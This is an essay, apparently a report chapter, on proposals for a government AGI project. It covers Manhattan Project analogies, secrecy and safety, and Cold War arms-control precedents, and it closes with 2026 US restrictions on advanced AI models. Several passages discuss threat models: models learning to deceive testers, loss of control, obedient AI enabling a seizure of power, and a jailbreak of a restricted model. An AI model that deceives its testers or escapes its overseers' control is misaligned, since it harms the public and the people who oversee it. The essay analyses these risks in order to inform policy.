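The best-known official proposal for a government AGI project is the top recommendation in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*. In November 2024, the commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it described as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That definition is close to superintelligence. The commission wanted the government to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the US defense procurement system, so that suppliers would have to fill the project's orders before others.

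Neither measure dealt with loss of control, and the commission's stated goal was American leadership. An official body can evidently call for a race without mentioning the danger campaigners warn about, so campaigners could not prevent such proposals by staying silent. But some of the officials they address will already be inclined to build superintelligence.

Congress's advisers did not push for an AGI project for long, at least in public. Katzke and Futerman wrote in December 2024 that the case for a race to AGI had not yet significantly influenced US military or industrial policy. None of the ten recommendations that USCC highlighted a year later asks for an AGI project, although one, on competition with China in advanced technology, is classified. The highlighted recommendations on AI mostly concern China's use of American chips. The commission wanted the government to track advanced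 chips, and to let Chinese customers rent the most powerful ones through the cloud but not buy them. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* includes a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to model weights.

Comparing AI to the Manhattan Project proved more popular than an actual government AI project of that kind. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. His department also posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* The administration now calls AI in general "Super Intelligence", and writes on the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* website that America is in a race for it and intends to win.

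The Genesis Mission, which officials have likened to the Manhattan Project, is very different from what the commission asked for. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research, with the help of 15 federal agencies, the national laboratories and private companies. *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, reports that in July 2026 the Energy Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The White House has promised more than $5 billion for the program, but none of this amounts to a secret attempt to build AGI.

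Even so, the Huxiu article's headline calls Genesis the Manhattan Project of the AI era. One article is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders think, but it shows how a slogan meant for Americans can present a civilian research program to Chinese readers as the successor to a bomb project.

By late 2026, only part of Landau-Taylor's prediction had come true. The US government had declared a race and was paying for research, but private companies still led the development of general AI, even after that year's security restrictions.

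### What a government project would change

A government AGI project would transfer the main decisions from company executives to officials, and perhaps to the president. At present the head of an AI company largely decides when to train or release a new model. Gibbons compares these executives to the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, because in both cases one person's choice could harm millions. Officials would care less about sales than a company does and more about military advantage.

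The effect on speed is harder to predict. With a DX rating and money from Congress, a project could get chips before anyone else and bring together researchers who now work for competing firms. But AI companies already raise enormous sums from investors, and government procurement is often slow. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) list limits on innovation among the possible downsides of combining all Western development in one project.

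They are also unsure how such a project would affect the race with China. If it moved faster than the companies, it might widen the American lead so much that both sides felt less pressure. It might also prompt China to speed up, which could cancel the gain. China's leaders can regard a private company's new model as a commercial product, at least for a while, but they could hardly see a Pentagon program that way.

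### How secrecy affects safety

A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power has good reasons to classify its work. Secrecy can keep model weights and training methods away from foreign spies, terrorists and criminals. But AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) argues that secret training would increase the risks of losing control of AGI and of a few people gaining too much power.

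Secrecy would reduce the number of people who could find mistakes. Outside researchers now discover many of the flaws in AI models by using them. Only people with security clearances could examine a classified model, and the project's managers would have a large say in who got access. Many alignment researchers are foreign citizens, who would have trouble getting a clearance. Researchers who did join might know only their own part of the project.

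Insiders would also find it harder to share what they learned. Suppose a researcher discovered that a common training method teaches models to deceive their testers. If the finding were classified, developers elsewhere might keep using the method, including those in China, whose failures would endanger Americans too. A researcher who thought managers were ignoring the problem could complain through official channels, but could go to prison for telling a journalist.

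Foreign governments would have the same difficulty as the public, with more serious consequences. Satellites might show them a large, heavily guarded data center without revealing whether the people inside were making AI safer, designing weapons or trying to build a superintelligence. A cautious government would assume the most dangerous of these. It would also have no way to know if the project had stopped, so a secret pause would give it no reason to pause its own work.

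Classified programs have some safeguards. The two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons review each other's work, and an AI program could copy that arrangement. A government could also keep the weights and training methods secret while publishing how capable its models were, what its tests had found and what it planned to build next. This would preserve much of the protection against theft and avoid much of the harm that secrecy does to safety. But publishing test results might reveal weaknesses or alarm a rival, so officials trying to win a race would be tempted to classify the results too.

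### The Manhattan Project after Germany's defeat

The physicist Leo Szilárd conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939 he drafted Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, which warned that Germany might build an atomic bomb and asked the government to support American research. Some of the people most alarmed by the weapon helped start the program that produced it. Aschenbrenner, in the chapter "IV. The Project" of *Situational Awareness*, expects the government to take up AGI in much the same way once scientists, executives and officials agree that it is close.

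The start of the Manhattan Project is an imperfect warning to campaigners for a halt, because Szilárd asked the government to build, whereas they ask it to stop. The project's later history is more troubling. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had learned that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project because its original purpose no longer existed, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then the project had a new purpose in the war against Japan.

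Scientists who objected had little effect. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago led by James Franck warned of a nuclear arms race and urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city. In July Szilárd and 69 colleagues signed a petition to President Truman, who did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima. An opinion article in Common Dreams attributes the scientists' failure to wartime secrecy, which it says suppressed their dissent. Secrecy did stop them from appealing to the public or Congress, but openness within the project would not have been enough, because the government's scientific advisers had considered and rejected a demonstration, the Franck committee's main proposal.

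Secrecy also hid the Manhattan Project from Americans more effectively than from the Soviet Union. Truman learned the details only when he became president in April 1945, and by then Soviet spies were already working inside the project. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but only after it had built and used the bomb.

How much of this would apply to AI is open to debate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, acknowledges that critics often reject AI proposals inspired by nuclear history because the two technologies differ, but concludes that this history can still inform policy. One important difference is that the Manhattan Project created a new industry under government control, while private companies already build advanced AI and sell it to the public. Gibbons quotes two experts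 who say that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful general technology that its users can improve. A government could hide its newest models, but thousands of outsiders would know roughly how to build them, and some would notice what it was doing.

### The case for a single project

Some people who fear loss of control see advantages in a single government project. Barnett and Scher, who oppose such a project, grant that it could apply safeguards centrally and limit the spread of dangerous capabilities. Hadshar and Davidson add that one project would give thieves fewer places to attack and might reduce racing among Western developers.

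The gain in security could be large. Suppose five companies each have a 20% chance per year of losing their most advanced model to foreign spies, and that these risks are independent. The chance that at least one loses its model is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%. If government protection cut each company's risk to 5%, the combined chance would fall to 23%. Merging the five into one equally well-protected project would cut it to 5%.

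These numbers are invented, but they show that most of the improvement could come from better protection, which a government might offer several companies without merging them. The last step also assumes that spies would find a merged project no more attractive than one of the companies. A merged project would probably be the most valuable target in the world, and if the government spent heavily on it to beat China, it might employ as many people who could leak its secrets as the companies did.

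A single project would also be easier to stop than five companies. The president could end it with one order, and its managers could pause for a safety problem without worrying that a domestic competitor would overtake them. For someone who thinks the companies will never stop by themselves, this is the best reason to accept a government project as a step towards a halt.

But someone in charge would have to want to stop. Barnett and Scher's research questions for a national project include how it could recognize that its strategy was too dangerous, and how it could then change to a safer one. Both would be hard for a project whose budget and staff depended on continuing.

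In their paper, published by the research organization Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson are very uncertain how these effects balance out. Their best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They would rather work on measures that help whether there is one project or several.

### Who would control the project

Katzke and Futerman warn that the people in charge of a superintelligence could overpower their own country's institutions. They argue that a race makes this more likely, because the public can't influence a project that has to be fast and secret.

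Anyone who wants to seize power in a modern state normally needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to carry out orders, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do those jobs and obeyed one person would remove this obstacle. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI began to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI might be able to decide what happens to the rest of the world. The project could give up some of that power, for instance by publishing its models or handing the weights to political leaders, but that would be its own choice. The danger is smaller if AI improves slowly.

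A government AGI project could still leave one person in control. The United States has had nuclear weapons for eighty years and still lets the president order their use alone. According to Gibbons, most Americans are uncomfortable with this, members of Congress have proposed bills to limit the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree. An AGI project could adopt a similar rule, such as requiring consent from Congress or a court before anyone changed whom the AI obeys, but outsiders would find it hard to check that a secret project was following the rule.

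Private control has its own dangers, which have led some people on the left to favor public ownership. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for the government to confiscate the AI companies instead of bailing them out. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and warns that the industry is embedding itself in the security state. Confiscation would take the technology from its current owners, but it would not settle whether anyone should keep developing it. It might also give the security agencies more direct control than they have now.

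### Safety standards in a military program

A government might also call its AI project safe while accepting more risk than the public would. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of AI safety has already helped bring AI into military use at lower standards. The two AI Now Institute researchers blame AI companies and some AI safety organizations. They say these groups cite an arms race with China and speculative dangers of extinction to justify adopting AI quickly, and set aside the tests that engineers apply to other dangerous systems.

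AI developers use familiar words in new ways, which is part of the problem. Engineers who work on aircraft or nuclear plants call a system safe if it has been shown not to harm people or its surroundings beyond an agreed limit. AI developers often call a model safe if it follows their intentions, or if testers failed to provoke dangerous behavior. A model could pass those tests and still make too many mistakes to help choose military targets. An official who hears only that the model is safe may not notice the difference in meaning.

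Khlaaf and West contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped build the atomic bomb and later developed methods for judging the risks of nuclear power. Starr thought that technical experts should estimate a risk and that democratic institutions should decide whether to accept it. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people per year, which is roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. His design target was thousands of times lower. The Cold War did not prevent engineers from setting such limits, so Khlaaf and West see no reason why competition with China should.

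But those limits were for power stations, and the bomb program is a less reassuring precedent. Starr observed that military organizations tend to put collective goals ahead of the risk to individuals. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy fits that description, because it put the risks of moving too slowly above those of imperfect alignment.

The criticism applies better to companies that sell AI to the armed forces than to campaigners for a halt, who want stricter limits. Khlaaf and West regard the danger of extinction as speculative, but the standard they defend would justify a halt if the danger were real. A project with a 1% chance per year of killing everyone would carry 100 times the risk allowed by Starr's upper limit.

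## What happened when earlier dangers were treated as security threats

Campaigners for a halt need security officials to decide that nobody, including their own country, should have a powerful technology. American officials have decided this a few times since 1945. At other times they have refused, even when they accepted that the danger was real.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt that the atomic bomb would start an arms race unless nations controlled it together. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later came to agree. He told President Truman that an uncontrolled race could end in a "disaster of civilization", as Summerscales recounts in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026), a history from the Los Alamos laboratory.

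Stimson took time to reach this view, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). In December 1944 he wanted political concessions from the Soviet Union in return for any atomic information. By September 1945 he had dropped this demand and proposed a simpler bargain, in which the Soviet Union would not build a bomb and the West would share peaceful atomic technology and promise not to use its own bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that his approaching retirement helped, because he could seek a legacy at little risk to himself. The former officials who praised Yudkowsky and Soares's book could also do so at little risk to themselves.

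In early 1946 a State Department committee turned the idea into a detailed plan, largely written by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The committee thought inspections alone would fail. It wanted an international authority to own every uranium and thorium mine and to run all atomic work with military uses. States would keep only licensed civilian activities, such as power plants. Nobody could make a bomb without uranium, however much they knew. The authority would spread its facilities across many countries, so no state would gain a head start if the system collapsed.

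Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the United Nations. Speaking in the name of all humanity, Baruch told delegates in June 1946 that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Williams (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, calls the plan revolutionary and his warning all too accurate. But to protect the United States, Baruch had changed the committee's plan. No country could veto the punishment of violators, which might include atomic attack. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until the system was running. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could abandon the process partway through, having given up very little.

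The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded by proposing the opposite order. Under his plan, every state would destroy its atomic weapons within three months, the veto would remain, and each country would punish its own violators. American officials could not accept this without a reliable way to catch cheating. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The number of atomic and hydrogen bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

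American security officials had never strongly wanted the plan to succeed. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told Congress in January 1946 that the country needed either an enforceable ban or "exclusive supremacy". He usually predicted that the Soviet Union would take about 20 years to build a bomb. He was confident partly because of a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so most people who heard the estimate couldn't check his reasoning. Officials who expected such a long monopoly saw little reason to trade it away.

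Some hard-headed officials did support international control, but Zaidi and Dafoe find that this support was weak and easily lost. The officials wanted to answer public fear of the bomb, and they could blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. By mid-1946, after a Soviet spy scandal and disputes over Iran and Turkey, both the administration and Moscow were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Campaigners for a halt could meet the same problem if officials endorse talks on superintelligence because the talks are popular, or because they expect the other side to refuse.

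*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, attributes the plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That explains much of the Soviet response, but the terms also favored the United States. Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Research discussed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* concludes that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. A fairer offer might have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail, though they caution that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

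A halt to superintelligence would avoid part of this problem, because neither side would have a finished weapon to surrender first. The United States would still give up its lead over China, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) estimates at about seven months. Controlling AI chips would resemble controlling uranium, which is a mixed precedent. By the 1950s prospectors had found so much uranium that owning all the mines was no longer practical. A halt based on chips would face a similar difficulty if developers learned to build dangerous AI with far fewer chips.

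In other respects the campaigners have a harder task than Stimson did. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, whereas everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima. The war had also left governments unusually willing to consider radical proposals. But governments could control the bomb, so an official in 1946 could believe every warning about atomic war and still feel safer with more bombs.

### Biological weapons

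On November 25, 1969, President Nixon ended a US program that had spent a quarter of a century turning diseases such as anthrax and Q fever into weapons. According to NTI's *United States Biological Overview*, he did so unilaterally, after an extensive policy review.

Scientists had campaigned against the program for years. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, argued that the United States did not need germ weapons and had good reason to keep other countries from wanting them. Public opinion had also turned against chemical and biological weapons after a 1968 nerve gas test in Utah apparently killed thousands of sheep. The defense secretary, Melvin Laird, favored ending the offensive program, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using such weapons.

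In public, Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. Of these cases, this one comes closest to the campaigners' warning about superintelligence, since officials rejected a weapon partly because nobody could control it once it was released.

According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said in private that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were slow and depended on the weather, so generals could not rely on them. They were also cheap, and if the United States showed that they worked, poorer countries might copy them and gain a way to threaten American cities. A world without them suited the United States, which was the strongest nuclear power. Nixon publicly cited the danger to mankind, but he could have reached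 the same decision from American interests alone.

Britain drafted the Biological Weapons Convention, which states began signing in 1972 and which took effect on March 26, 1975. *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* describes it as the first multilateral agreement to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. The United States could accept a ban without inspections because it had already stopped making the weapons and relied on its nuclear arsenal to deter anyone who had not.

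The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built a biological weapons program that Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, calls the largest ever and the only one whose capacity approached that of nuclear weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the program continued. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992. Finke notes that no country has ever withdrawn from the convention, although the United States and Russia have each accused the other of breaking it. The lack of withdrawals does not show that members comply, because a government that can cheat in secret has no need to leave.

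*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares the difficulty of verifying limits on AI to that of verifying the convention. In both cases, peaceful and forbidden work can use the same equipment and skills. But the consequences of missing a violation would be very different. The secret Soviet program endangered millions of people without giving Moscow power over Washington. If officials believe that a secret superintelligence could give its owner such power, they will not accept a ban without inspections, however much they dislike the technology.

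The Sverdlovsk leak is also relevant to campaigners who hope an accident will change officials' minds. It gave Soviet leaders direct proof that the program could kill their own citizens, and they hid the evidence. They could do so because the accident was local and the program was secret. A larger accident, or one at a company with many customers, would be harder to conceal.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

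In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave themselves almost undefended against each other's nuclear missiles. Strategists on both sides had come to see missile defense as a threat to peace.

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 warheads, and one builds 100 interceptors that can each stop one warhead. The interceptors would do little against a surprise attack by all 1,000. But if their owner struck first and destroyed 900 enemy warheads on the ground, the interceptors could stop the remaining 100. They would therefore be most useful to a country that struck first, so the other country would build more missiles or be tempted to fire early in a crisis.

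Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967. Kosygin found it strange that anyone would object to defensive weapons. The Joint Chiefs and many members of Congress wanted a missile defense too, and the Johnson administration announced a small one that year. Prominent physicists, including Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, argued that cheap decoys could fool it, and people who lived near the planned sites protested. In 1969 the Senate came within one vote of blocking the system.

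By then Soviet planners also had reason to fear an expensive contest that neither side could win. The 1972 treaty allowed each country to defend two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a later agreement cut this to one site. Satellites could see the large radars that a nationwide defense would need, so each side could check for them without sending inspectors. Soviet resistance to foreign inspectors had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan, and Summerscales explains that it lasted for decades, until technical advances let each side watch the other from a distance.

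The treaty is the best precedent for persuading officials with national security arguments. McNamara appealed to the national interest, arguing that a weapon built for protection would make the United States less safe because of how its rival would respond. Katzke and Futerman make the same argument about superintelligence in *The Manhattan Trap*. Finke also sees a resemblance, because under the treaty each side gave up a possible military advantage and accepted limits on technology that did not yet exist.

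But the same kind of reasoning later worked against the treaty. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a large missile defense system that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Three years later, in Reykjavik, he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. The talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine research on the system to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Reagan saw missile defense as a way to protect people from nuclear weapons, so he found it hard to give up even in exchange for disarmament.

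Either country could leave the treaty if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its "supreme interests". President George W. Bush used this clause in December 2001, and the United States left six months later. Bush said the treaty kept the government from developing protection against missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and the new threats came from countries that had never signed. Russia objected but did little at the time, because its arsenal could still overwhelm any defense the United States was likely to build.

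Such a change of mind would be more dangerous for a halt. If a country left and built a superintelligence, the others might have no equivalent of Russia's arsenal to fall back on. Finke would include a withdrawal clause only if some country outside the agreement might develop advanced AI, and suggests four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a major data center has taken. Otherwise, Finke would leave the clause out, partly because of how states have used such clauses in the past. But a government that feared for its survival might withdraw even without a clause allowing it.

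### Nuclear winter

In a paper published in 1983, five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block the sun for weeks or months. In their main scenario, temperatures in the interior of continents fell to between -15 and -25°C, cold enough to destroy harvests around the world. Sagan announced the results in a popular magazine and at a public conference before the paper appeared in a scientific journal.

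The prediction of nuclear winter changed the usual account of nuclear danger because it meant that a country that launched a large attack might starve its own people even if its enemy never fired back. In that respect, nuclear winter is a closer parallel to an uncontrolled superintelligence than the atomic bomb of 1946 was, because winning would not protect a country from either.

In a short report to Congress in 1985, the Pentagon granted that nuclear winter was possible, stressed how uncertain the calculations were, and concluded that the danger strengthened the case for what it was already doing. It argued that deterrence would prevent the war and that Reagan's missile defense would reduce the number of explosions if one came. The department could thus accept the scientists' warning without dropping any program, whereas accepting it in full would have meant asking whether its largest war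 plans amounted to national suicide.

The calculations were indeed uncertain. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a better model and found much milder cooling, closer to a nuclear autumn. Later studies have again predicted severe cooling after a large war, and specialists still argue about how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. Campaigners who warn about superintelligence face the same objection, because no one can test their predictions by experiment, and a department that dislikes a warning can always ask for more research.

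Some political leaders took the idea of nuclear winter more seriously. In a 1985 interview, Reagan recalled that a volcanic eruption had once caused a year without a summer, and asked what a full nuclear exchange would do. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models of American and Russian scientists had been a great stimulus to act. In 1987 the two men signed a treaty that eliminated an entire class of nuclear missiles.

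It is hard to tell how much nuclear winter contributed. Reagan had said in 1982, before the scientists published, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West. The episode is fair evidence that a warning about everyone's survival can reach a president whose defense department resists it, though campaigners would still need that department's help to enforce a halt.

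### The ozone agreement

Governments have also restrained a dangerous technology with almost no help from their armed forces. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British researchers reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. People feared skin cancer and crop damage. The officials who took up the problem worked mostly in environment and foreign ministries.

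Finke explains that the Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states mainly to research and left restrictions to later agreements. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments phased the chemicals out. Nearly every country has joined the protocol, and none has left.

This success was due largely to the nature of the problem. A country that cheated by making more CFCs, the gases used in refrigerators, would have gained a little money but no power to dominate others. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits as it prepared to sell substitutes. Treaty members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and richer members later paid poorer ones to switch.

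Diplomats reached the ozone agreement without framing the problem as a military one, but they also had no military rivalry to overcome, and nobody can separate the effects of these two conditions. The agreement therefore cannot show that campaigners should avoid security agencies. Its two-stage design does carry over to AI. Finke recommends that an AI agreement begin with a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for resuming development. Governments could then accept limits before they agreed on when it would be safe to lift them.

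### What Sears's cases can prove

Nathan Sears drew on much of this history for his theory that great powers fail to protect humanity when national rivalry shapes how they see a threat. His dissertation considers ten attempts to rally states against a danger to everyone. He judges that the great powers at least partly agreed to act on four of them: nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the ozone hole. They did not agree on the control of atomic energy in the 1940s, the abolition of nuclear weapons, AI, biodiversity loss, or climate change, which he counts twice, for the early talks on global warming and for the more recent climate emergency.

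He examined three of the ten closely: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards, according to the summary in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*.

Three cases are few for a theory with three explanatory variables, and one of the cases was still unfolding when he wrote. The atomic talks and the biological convention also differed in much more than language. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history, while in 1969 it was giving up a weapon it had little use for. Officials could have made different choices even if they had described both weapons in the same words.

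Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who admired the work, doubts some of the scoring. He asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success when the Soviet Union cheated on such a scale. If it is counted as a failure, Sears's list has three successes and seven failures, and none of the cases he examined closely is a success. Sears also judged failure partly by whether states reduced the danger, so his verdict on a case can depend on how much reduction he considered enough.

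Belfield also wonders why the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is missing, since it seems an excellent example of great-power cooperation. Including it would complicate the theory. McNamara appealed to American security, as the officials who gave up biological weapons mostly did, while Baruch appealed to the fate of the whole world to promote a plan that preserved American superiority. A researcher who counted references to humanity and to the nation in their arguments might well have expected the opposite results.

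Sears's central observation holds despite these objections, because rivalry did help to defeat the Baruch Plan. But the objections weaken the further claim that any national security argument leads to a race. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) describes Sears himself as largely positive about using security language for dangers to humanity, provided that the aim is to protect humanity.

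Of the ten cases, only AI involves a technology that might escape its builder and act against everyone. This gap in the evidence matters more for superintelligence than any dispute over scoring. Nuclear winter would have harmed the attacker too, but only after someone chose to fire. Germs can spread beyond their target, but they do not make plans or resist containment. History therefore can't show how officials would behave if they believed that merely finishing a weapon might destroy their own country. They might find restraint easier than in any earlier case, but someone would first have to convince them of the danger without a disaster like Hiroshima as evidence.

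### When officials accepted restraint

The decisions in these cases varied with how much officials thought they needed the weapon and what they thought would happen if a rival cheated.

| Decision | Did US leaders think they could do without it? | What did they expect if a rival cheated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1946 | No, they expected a long monopoly | A disastrous loss of superiority | No agreement |
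| Biological weapons, 1969–1972 | Yes, they had nuclear weapons | Little harm to the balance of power | Ban without inspections |
| Missile defense, 1972 | Yes, it was costly and easy to fool | They would see it in time to respond | Verified limits |
| Missile defense, 2001 | No, they feared attacks from new countries | Cheating was no longer the main worry | Withdrawal |

Whenever American leaders accepted restraint, they still had nuclear weapons to protect the country. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a state can reliably strike back after an attack. The state can then safely limit other weapons, and even its own defenses. They see no obvious point at which more powerful AI would stop being useful. Officials who think of superintelligence as a better weapon will therefore always have a reason to want more of it.

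Restraint also became easier once each side could hurt the other. The research reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* attributes the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons to this change. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree while only one of them had the bomb, but once both were vulnerable, they shared an interest in keeping it from everyone else. By this reasoning, an agreement on AI might be more likely if the contest were close than if the United States had a large lead, provided both governments understood how much they stood to lose.

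The armed forces rarely pushed for restraint. The Joint Chiefs opposed giving up biological weapons completely, and they wanted missile defenses when McNamara did not. Presidents and civilian defense secretaries, who had heard from scientists and could overrule the generals, made the decisions to hold back. An advocate might therefore do better with a defense secretary or a national security adviser than with the services, although these officials' successors can reverse their decisions, as Bush did.

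Superintelligence would meet these conditions only if officials saw it much as Nixon described germs, as something no one could control once it was loose. They would then be giving up a danger to themselves rather than an advantage. If a rival cheated, they would have reason to respond with better inspections and sabotage, since building their own superintelligence would only add to the risk. An official who expects a superintelligence to obey its owner is in the same position as Groves, who could expect a monopoly and had nothing to replace it with.

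## What governments restricted when they treated advanced AI as a security risk

In 2026 the US government began restricting advanced AI on national security grounds. It cut foreigners off from one company's best models, delayed another company's release, and reportedly persuaded three companies to suspend a line of research. These actions are the best evidence so far about the last steps of the campaigners' plan, in which officials who see AI as a threat decide to stop it and can secure an agreement to do so.

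Campaigners for a halt need to know what each government action restricted, what officials named as the threat, whether they published their reasons or kept them secret, and whether the action made an agreement with other states easier or harder to reach. Officials can limit who uses a model, when a company releases it, or what the company develops, but only limits on development resemble a halt. The threat they name can be the AI itself or a human enemy who might use it.

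| Event in 2026 | What officials limited | Threat they feared | What they kept secret | Effect on an agreement between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request about Mythos, spring | Access | Hackers who might obtain the model | Their standards, if they had any | None |
| Review order, June 2 | Nothing by force | Hackers and foreign adversaries | The tests and the finished framework | None |
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12–30 | Access | Foreign users | The order and the evidence for it | Slightly away |
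| Delay of GPT-5.6, June 26 | Release | Misuse of its hacking skills | The standard they applied | None |
| Talks with China, May–November | Nothing | Military AI without human control | Most of what the leaders agreed | Towards |
| Pause in cryptography research, autumn | Development, in one field | Foreign code-breakers, especially China | The findings and methods | Away |

As far as anyone outside government knows, none of these acts limited how powerful a model a company could train.

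### From safety to security

Governments changed how they talked about AI before they restricted anything. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and ministers told it to focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. A few months later the United States renamed its safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The renamings themselves imposed no restrictions, and the British institute still studies loss of control.

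American policy changed in substance as well as in name. President Biden's 2023 order on AI dealt partly with alignment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), President Trump's order of June 2026 continued a shift towards security, which means protecting AI and other computer systems from attackers. That focus fits security professionals' habit of thinking first of human enemies.

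### Limits on who could use the models

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found and exploited flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, this pushed the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper.

Within weeks the White House asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to any more customers. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports two apparent reasons. Officials feared that malicious users would gain access to the model's hacking skills, and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. The second reason suggests that officials wanted to keep using Mythos themselves. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects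 American ones, was already testing it.

No law gave the White House this power. Anthropic could have refused, but that would have worsened its already poor relations with the administration. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

The next restriction came on June 12, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut both models off for everyone.

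Five Democratic senators wrote in an August letter that the department had cited a national security concern without disclosing it (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026, from Senator Mark Warner's office). By their account, the concern was later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's restrictions, and the department and Anthropic negotiated in private. Some trusted partners got Mythos 5 back on June 26, and the department lifted the order completely on June 30. The government had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

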